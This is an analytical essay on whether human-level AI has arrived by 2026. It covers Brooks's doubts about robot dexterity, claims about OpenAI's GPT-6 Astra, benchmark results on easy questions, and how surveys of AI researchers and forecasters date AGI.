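In September 2025 Brooks argued, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, that the robot makers Figure and Tesla would fail in their plans to teach humanoids manual skills from video of people at work. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. The companies hope that a network will learn dexterity from enough examples, as earlier networks learned to label photographs.

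Brooks points out that earlier networks learned from signals that had already been processed. For speech systems, engineers typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate each frame into frequency bands. They could do this because telephone engineers had already found out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Photography and writing had likewise preserved what viewers and readers need. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

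The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Biologists have identified 15 families of neurons that take part in touch. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to stretching of the skin, and others to the vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also detect length and force. A video can show where the fingers are on a glass, but not how hard they press or whether their grip is about to fail. It also can't show how someone finds their keys by feel at the bottom of a bag.

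Brooks cites evidence from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. Researchers there filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. They then numbed her fingertips and asked her to do it again. She repeatedly failed to pick up a match, fumbled to turn it the right way around, and took about four times as long.

The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence about machines. The woman had learned to light matches before she lost feeling in her fingers, whereas a robot could learn from the start with different sensors. When a reader made this point, Brooks replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. His argument is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests, and does not rule out a humanoid that learns from touch as well as sight. A group at MIT has built a device that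 collects some of the missing touch data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimeters away and controls the robot's fingers by moving their own. Sensors on the robot hand record what it touches, and the person feels some of the force at its joints.

Another reader compared video with text, arguing that skeptics used to say machines could not master language without experiencing what words refer to, and that language models proved them wrong, so enough video might be sufficient for dexterity. A weakness of the comparison is that a language model learns from text, which is also what it has to produce, whereas a robot has to produce forces, which video does not record. The robot would have to infer them from visible effects, such as a sponge changing shape.

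Brooks also thinks companies are trying to teach robots the wrong thing. Their usual method, reinforcement learning, produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next movement from current sensor readings. He suspects people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has a commercial interest in this dispute, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

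### Why larger walking robots are more dangerous

Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Most humanoids have stiff bodies and powerful motors that put a lot of energy into correcting a stumble. If the correction fails, that energy goes into fast-moving metal legs.

A robot's mass grows with the cube of its height if its proportions stay the same. A robot 50% taller has 1.5³ = 3.375 times the mass, and one twice as tall has 2³ = 8 times the mass. Brooks says that the energy its motors must supply grows by the same factors. The energy released in a fall grows even faster, because a taller robot also falls farther. A robot twice as tall falls twice as far, so its fall releases 8 × 2 = 16 times the energy. A full-size humanoid may therefore be dangerous even if a half-size one seems harmless at a trade show.

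Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't hold up an adult who is getting out of bed. They also can't rely on the usual emergency button, because a balancing robot may fall when it loses power. A commenter writing for the maker of the humanoid Digit answered that factories can keep such robots away from workers, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter expected a version that could safely leave its enclosure within 24 months, or by about late 2027. Brooks replied, "Please don't hold your breath". The problem could keep humanoids out of homes for years, but it comes from their bodies and motors and doesn't limit what a machine can learn.

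### What robots could do in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review for Epoch AI, assessed how well the best robots performed 14 tasks without human control. Eleven of the tasks were industrial or household jobs that involve handling objects. Only one of these, picking varied items in warehouses, was in full commercial use, with reliability above 99% according to roboticists interviewed for the review. Robots had done three others reasonably well in laboratories: sorting packages, folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom. The remaining seven, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, were further behind. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, a person put in all the screws.

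Most leading systems use large models that train on broad data before learning particular tasks. The Toyota Research Institute tested this approach in 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In nearly every case, a broadly trained model, after further training on the tasks, matched or beat models that had learned only one task. These trials are better evidence than a company video, and they suggest that broad training helps robots as it helped language models.

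Unfamiliar places are a harder test for robots. The company Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes and then tried it in new ones. The model performed almost as well as one trained on the test homes, though it often failed on the first attempt. The company also reports that its robots successfully fold T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time.

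Physical Intelligence has also attempted a challenge that Brooks used to show how far robots had to go. His colleague Benjie Holson had listed 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. The company reported an average success rate of about 52% on the tasks it tried, using less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of them. Its robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill" without force sensing. But the robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company did not show it opening an unfamiliar lock.

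These results weaken Brooks's claim that demonstrations of robot hands do not generalize well beyond one task, since some robots can now handle new homes and new clothes. They don't contradict his dates for products. They also don't show that video alone is enough, because the robots had task-specific training too. Independent tests in unfamiliar homes would be more convincing than the company's own figures. In October 2026, no robot could reliably do all the steps of laundry, according to Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*.

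People in the industry and professional forecasters are divided. The head of one robotics company said at a humanoid robot conference in December 2025 that the field had "a very, very big hill to climb" (Fortune, 2025). On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of forecasts about manual jobs to 2035, one professional forecaster called humanoids experimental and immature, while another comment described large effects as nearly inevitable. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote the Epoch AI review, added that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots.

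A robot that works a quarter as fast as a person for 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work. Replacing 7 million people who each work eight hours a day would take about 11 million such robots, even if they could do everything the people did.

### Does human-level intelligence include physical skill?

A paralyzed person can be a brilliant physicist, so intelligence does not require working hands. Likewise, a robot with clever software may fail to thread a needle because its fingers are crude. But handling objects also takes perception, prediction and planning, which are mental abilities by any ordinary standard. Excluding all physical work would therefore exclude some of the intelligence it requires.

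Letting a person control a robot remotely is one way to tell hardware limits from software limits. If the person can do the job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the software falls short. If the person fails too, better software may not help. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked in offices and on campuses, says that people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. In those cases the robot's body could do more than its software could. The match experiment suggests a hardware limit instead, because the woman knew exactly what to do and still struggled without feeling in her fingertips.

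Forecasters often avoid the question of robotics by restricting their definition of AGI to non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if, in every "primarily non-physical occupation", it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The definition covers accountants, lawyers and programmers but mostly excludes plumbers and nurses, so a machine could meet it without being able to climb stairs or hold a match.

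Most of Brooks's objection then no longer applies. He distinguishes being situated (responding to what is happening here and now) from being embodied (exchanging forces with the world). A talking robot that reads a customer's mood and answers suitably is situated but hardly embodied, and much office work requires no more than that. His doubts about lasting memory, and about whether machines understand people as a six-year-old does, would still apply, because neither ability requires hands. The restricted definition also does not guarantee an early date. The institute's experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

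Brooks's objection applies in full if the definition of human-level AI covers every occupation. The machine must then lift a patient without hurting her, find a leak behind a wall by touch, and carry a sofa down a narrow staircase. If Brooks is right that robots will still be far less dexterous than people in 2036, no machine will meet this definition by then, even if AI has surpassed every lawyer and mathematician. Someone could consistently expect human-level AI by 2030 under a definition that excludes physical work, and no earlier than 2045 under one that includes it.

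The gap between the two dates depends partly on whether the first kind of AI can speed up work on the second. A system that outperformed the best human engineers could design better robot hands, write better control software and plan experiments around the clock. Brooks's estimates are based on technologies people developed without such help, so they may be too long for robots. But people would still have to build the hands, test them on real objects and manufacture them by the million, and a faster designer would not shorten all of those steps equally.

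## The 2026 claims that human-level AI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The paper appeared in Nature seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The four researchers work in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They did not count physical skill, so Brooks's doubts about robot hands do not apply to their claim. In September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived with Astra. By the end of the year, the best systems could settle famous mathematical problems but still got wrong some questions that most people find easy.

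### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the mental tasks a person can do. They look for breadth across fields as different as mathematics and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each field. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. The machine also does not have to think as people do.

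They also reject the idea of one decisive test. People judge a colleague's intelligence from conversation and from the problems the colleague solves, and they grow more confident as examples accumulate. Chen and colleagues treat machines the same way and sort the evidence into three levels:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
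- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries

They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels and pointed out that few people reach the third. Researchers at the University of California San Diego had found in March 2025 that people in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked real people.

The evidence of expert performance is strong, but it covers much less than "almost all" mental tasks. Schools and employers trust examinations because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who wins a medal at the mathematics olympiad can almost certainly read a clock, keep track of a week's appointments and learn the routines of a new office. A model's abilities are less reliably correlated, so an olympiad result is weaker evidence of what else it can do.

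A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought the four had set the bar low, because a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person. The commenter compared the four to people who fire a projectile from a huge cannon and claim to have achieved flight. Chollet would agree, since he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. But an employer who only needs the work done would care about the energy used only because of what it costs.

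### Hawking, the oracle and the look-up table

Chen and three colleagues answer a series of objections, and philosophers discussed several of the answers on Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The four answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body and pursued goals of his own. Daniel Story noticed that the four first define general intelligence by what people can do, then call the inclusion of tasks that involve movement a bias. Story is right about the inconsistency, but a definition can easily avoid it by covering only non-physical work from the start, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does.

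The four accept that language models do not set their own goals. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and say that an oracle that answered accurately would still be intelligent. That is plausible, but choosing what to work on is also a mental task. A scientist has to decide which experiment is worth a year of work, and a manager has to notice a problem that nobody has reported. An oracle that never does either does not meet the definition the four began with.

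They excuse made-up facts by arguing that people have false memories too. A reader replied that a professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky, while a model's errors are much harder to predict. This matters in practice because people can check the shaky answers if they know which ones they are.

Chen and colleagues say of slow learning that a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably do better if both had to learn an unfamiliar game by next month, and many jobs are more like the unfamiliar game.

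The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the definition itself. He argued that a large enough table could in principle contain a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concluded that how a system produces its answers matters. His example shows that good answers are not the same as intelligence. It is a weaker reason to doubt today's models, because no computer could store such a table. Maudlin granted this and said his point was about the concept of intelligence. Like Searle's rooms, the table gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task.

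### Brockman and Huang on Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler quotes.

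His main reason was computer use, an agent's ability to look at the screen and work the mouse and keyboard as a person would. Until then, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and many programs offered no way to connect. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called computer use almost a universal connector. He also said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Computer use is valuable, but it is one ability, and being good at it does not demonstrate general intelligence.

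Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans. AGI Society found no particular definition in his statement, and in the interview Brockman called AGI "blurry" and said people have their own definitions. OpenAI's phrase is itself vague. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and with which tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

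Huang wrote on September 6 that AGI had arrived, without defining it. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Texas, who had called the site the birthplace of AGI. NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post mentioned that another 400,000 of its chips would soon come online. The claim could still be true, but given his financial interest, readers need an argument for it, and he didn't offer one.

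In March, Fortune (2026) reports, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang accepted this test and said that AGI had already been achieved. He had in mind an app that becomes popular briefly and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero, according to R&D World. Investors' enthusiasm can make a company worth $1 billion for a few weeks, so the result of the test depends on the market at least as much as on the AI's ability.

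### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an organization of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with proposed tests for general intelligence. The table lists some of those tests and the relevant evidence about Astra.

| Test | What a machine has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass as a person in conversation | Earlier GPT models only |
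| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% with its reasoning preserved between moves, 62.7% without |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Partial: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Do at least eight of the ten | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
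| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | None; it would need a robot |
| Robot student test | Attend a university and earn a degree as students do | No known attempt |

Astra's clearest pass is on ARC-AGI-3, though only in one of the two setups. It would very probably pass Turing's test too, since a much weaker model did. Its clearest failure is on the ten tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* gives Marcus's estimate, and Marcus is a party to the bet, but nobody appears to have claimed that Astra could do eight of them.

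The employment test is the hardest to judge. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted to know what share of human jobs a machine could do acceptably, and no benchmark measures that directly. OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. A test samples tasks that somebody could write down and mark, so a score of 59.3% does not mean that Astra can do 59.3% of jobs. Many jobs also include physical work, which these tests leave out.

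The AGI Society cautions that Astra formalized and verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof but did not find it. One system's achievements are not evidence that a different system has general intelligence, though they can support the claim that AI companies collectively have the abilities in question.

### What the best systems could do by December

The strongest evidence that human-level AI has arrived comes from mathematics. Marcus said the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used brute force, but that description doesn't fit a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the paper. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal model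 at Anthropic found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Very few people could have done this, so nobody can reasonably say that AI only handles routine work. Ben Goertzel told Musser in September that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. That may be true of the way he uses it, but it is hard to say of a system that finds a short argument specialists had missed for decades.

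Agents often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, especially where the result is easy to check. They have also improved quickly at other professional work on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded less often. In OpenAI's demonstrations and examples, Astra laid out a circuit board, formatted a legal contract and filled in a draft tax return. These results come from the company selling the model, and a demonstration shows what a system can do at its best, which may differ from how it usually performs.

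Brockman gave two less polished examples in the Stratechery interview. A month before a deadline, OpenAI's chip designers let a model keep optimizing their design without reading its changes in detail. When they read the changes later, they found improvements that were on their own list but that they would never have gotten to. They could take this risk because they had written the design so that software could verify it. OpenAI had also spent months writing instructions to show its models the right way to do things within the company, and a number of these instructions now make Astra's results worse. The second example is a better sign of generality, because it suggests that Astra can find good methods that nobody prescribed.

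### Easy questions that models get wrong

Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost all people at others, and therefore not yet AGI. After Astra's release, Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They based the questions on ones that at least one model had already gotten wrong. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the same five averaged 86%.

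A few random mistakes are enough to cause this. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are random, its chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions would score 97% whether it had to answer each question correctly once or five times in a row. Most of the additional failures were therefore on questions that the model could answer, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

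Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Longer reasoning cannot restore a detail that the model missed in the image. This weakness could be serious for computer use, where the agent works from what is on the screen. But it may be easier to fix than a failure of reasoning, since better image processing might be enough.

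Walsh's prediction looks likely to hold, but his standard is strict. People also misread signs, lose count and fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A fair comparison would test people on the same repeated questions and variants. The result does show that a company cannot leave a model unsupervised on work where one error in every few dozen easy decisions would be expensive.

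### Written notes and open-ended work

A model's weights stay fixed during use, so an agent that works for a company for six months can keep notes but does not improve with practice as an employee does. Brockman regards the difference as a detail. He cares about whether a system adapts to its user, and he said that notes on a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". He recalled that two years earlier, people had expected models to need very long working memories to adapt in this way.

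He is probably right for many purposes. A note that a certain client hates phone calls works just as well as remembering it. Notes are less useful for tacit knowledge, such as how to tell from a draft that its writer has misunderstood the assignment. An employee gets better at this over hundreds of drafts, while the agent reads its notes each morning with the same underlying skill it had on the first day. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, which suggests that notes leave something out even within a single game. The company can train a new version on what the agent did, but new versions come months apart and may not learn what a particular office needed.

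Open-ended work is the other large weakness. Leading agents failed most of the professional assignments in the Berkeley test. Real situations seldom have the fixed rules and definite goals of ARC Prize's games. Developers can automatically check a proof or a program, but not a plan to merge two departments. It may take a year to see whether the plan worked, and even then people will disagree about why it did or didn't.

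This also limits what the mathematical results can establish. The invariant subspace problem was extremely hard, but anyone with the right training can confirm the answer. A system that excels wherever answers can be confirmed, and does much less well elsewhere, meets the Nature article's requirement of depth in several fields but still falls short of doing almost all the mental tasks that a person can.

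### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: people set the pace

Even if Brockman is right that AGI is here, next year may not bring much change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how soon the effects come will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

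The three differ from ordinary AI skeptics in taking seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They want governments and other institutions to reform, and they consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

Astra's release partly supports them. OpenAI delayed it for more safety testing because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems, then gave it first to a limited set of organizations. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

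More capable AI can also remove some of the obstacles that slow organizations down. A hospital that once needed a connector for each old record system may not need one if an agent can use those systems through the screen. The hospital still has to decide who checks the agent's work, who is responsible for its mistakes and which records it may open. Brockman himself listed guardrails, oversight and tracking among the problems that computer use leaves unsolved. Software can shorten the delay from connecting systems much more than the delay from making these decisions, so the pace may vary considerably between types of work.

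### Raising the bar and lowering it

The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in her book *Machines Who Think*, and a well-known saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Musser sees the opposite habit in today's leading companies, which he says have been trying to collapse the distinction between machine and human. Checking dates is a good way to test either charge, because a standard that someone stated before the result and kept afterward has not moved.

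Deep Blue is the usual example of the AI effect. Many people had regarded championship chess as a mark of intelligence, but after the computer won in 1997, critics dismissed its victory as brute force. They were partly justified, because the machine could do nothing else. The match showed that chess does not require general intelligence, and it was reasonable for people to change their minds about that. But people who were wrong about chess should also be less sure that the next task requires true intelligence.

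People long treated passing Turing's test as a strong sign of AGI, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* now calls the test "defunct". Anyone who accepted it until GPT-4.5 passed, and only then found it too easy, can be accused of changing the standard. That accusation doesn't apply to Searle, who rejected the test in 1980.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition of AGI that scores systems in ten domains of human cognition, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Marcus and Brundage had agreed on those tasks in December 2024, before that definition appeared and almost two years before Astra, so he did not make the test harder in response to the model. Forrester's complaint that the test is too hard is more convincing.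 A machine could fail it and still match most people, because almost no one can make Nobel-caliber discoveries or write Pulitzer-caliber books.

In their 2023 announcement, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used "general" to mean the opposite of "narrow", as the researchers who popularized the term had, so it is wrong to accuse them of lowering the bar. But the announcement is not evidence that machines match people.

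Huang is the clearest example of lowering the standard. In March he accepted a test that a short-lived app could pass, and in September he named no test. Brockman's case is similar. OpenAI's charter already set a demanding standard, which requires that systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence Brockman gave does not meet it, because much of that work is physical and Astra's results on office tasks are far from perfect. If he meant an easier standard, he did not say what it was.

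## What surveys of researchers say about timing

Brockman and Huang gave their own opinions, and both lead companies that gain if people believe them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task people do. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the combined forecast was an even chance by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the date for an even chance was 2098. The view that human-level AI is "not within decades" is therefore close to the researchers' forecast for occupations, though far from their forecast for tasks.

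### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone whose contact details it could find. About 15% took part. *FAQ* describes how Grace's team tried to keep people with strong views from dominating the results. The team described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents $50, and sent several reminders to people who did not reply. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

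AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It excluded replies from people it had invited by mistake, analyzed the rest, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. That assumption excludes some reasons for expecting a late date, such as a world war.

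This definition is demanding because it covers physical work and takes cost into account. A machine that matched the best surgeon but cost twice as much would not meet it. A researcher could agree with Chen and colleagues that AI already has human-level intelligence and still not expect HLMI until 2060.

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI and of what AI Impacts calls full automation of labor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the years for the first three surveys, and Portfolio reports those for the fourth.

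| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

By this measure, HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from a change in what researchers expected.

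Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The wider pool of respondents does not seem to explain it, because researchers who had published in the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues also asked in both years about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that takes payments. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, since a task that researchers expect within ten years cannot move thirteen years earlier. The year's events may also have changed researchers' general outlook more than their opinion of particular tasks.

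### Averaging thousands of forecasts

Each respondent gave three answers about HLMI, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers to estimate the probability of HLMI by each year. They then averaged the curves to get a combined forecast, which reaches 50% in 2047.

An average forecast can be one that hardly any respondent holds. If three researchers gave a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of human-level AI by 2047, their combined forecast would be 50%. The 2023 survey's 10% chance by 2027 would result if one researcher in five gave 50% and everyone else gave zero. Respondents did disagree widely. The large sample lets AI Impacts measure the average precisely, but Grace and colleagues warn that this precision does not mean the researchers agreed.

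The method cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI is impossible. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so anyone who would say "never" can appear in the average only as someone who expects HLMI extremely late.

Other summaries of the same answers can give quite different dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, lists the median answers for full automation of labor: a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Counted from 2016, the 50% date is 2116, 20 years earlier than the table's date for the same survey.

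### Every task but not every job

AI Impacts defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This sounds much like HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and once machines can do every task, there should be few if any jobs they cannot do. A consistent forecaster would put the two dates close together, but in all four surveys they are more than half a century apart.

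The 2023 HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people, and the full automation forecast used answers from 774. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions on average, and the gap between the forecasts does not come from comparing two kinds of expert.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could account for some of the gap, but it could account for all 69 years only if respondents thought a catastrophe very likely.

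The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and, say, kindergarten teachers has hard cases in mind, while someone who reads "every task" in the HLMI question may think mostly of desk work. If this is what happened, the HLMI dates are too early, because respondents forgot about the tasks that will take longest to automate.

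The dates for full automation could instead be too late, because the word "occupation" may make respondents think of licenses, unions and customers who prefer a human, even though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

A third possibility is that researchers think a job is more than its tasks. For example, a head teacher sets timetables, calms parents and hires staff, but also decides which of these matters most on a given day. But that decision is also a task, so HLMI as defined would include it.

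None of these explanations is established, so any single date for "what experts expect" depends on which question the writer chose. For example, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts gave its headline figure for 2022 as 37 years and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about full automation biased it. Averaging the dates does not help, because the midpoint of 2042 and 2098 is 2070, which no group of respondents gave as an answer to any question.

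Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the wording of its questions almost identical. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed, and the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Since 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, the HLMI date has moved 18 years earlier and the full automation date 66 years earlier.

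### Seventeen years or thirty-four

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The two versions should produce the same probability curve. A person who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years should put the chance within 20 years at a little over 50%.

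In the 2023 survey, researchers who were given probabilities and asked to name years put a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2040, 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The question with fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Even the 2057 forecast was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, so the difference in wording does not explain the change between those two surveys.

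Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation.

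That agreement gives some support to the earlier date. But the method covers only the areas respondents work in, and AI researchers are unlikely to work on plumbing or nursing. It also assumes a constant pace of progress, whereas 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

Such inconsistencies suggest that most researchers have no settled forecast, but work one out when asked, and that the form of the question affects their answer. Grace herself calls individual experts' predictions unreliable. If one researcher says 2030 and another says 2090, at least one will be badly wrong. The average could still be accurate, but only if individual errors canceled out.

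### The LEAP panel in the spring of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly of world events.

In the eighth round of its survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a definition of AGI that requires a machine to beat leading professionals at non-physical work. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

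Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. An overall forecast has to combine the two:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result, but reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence. On these figures, the median expert saw a 40% chance that the panel would not agree by 2065 that AGI had arrived.

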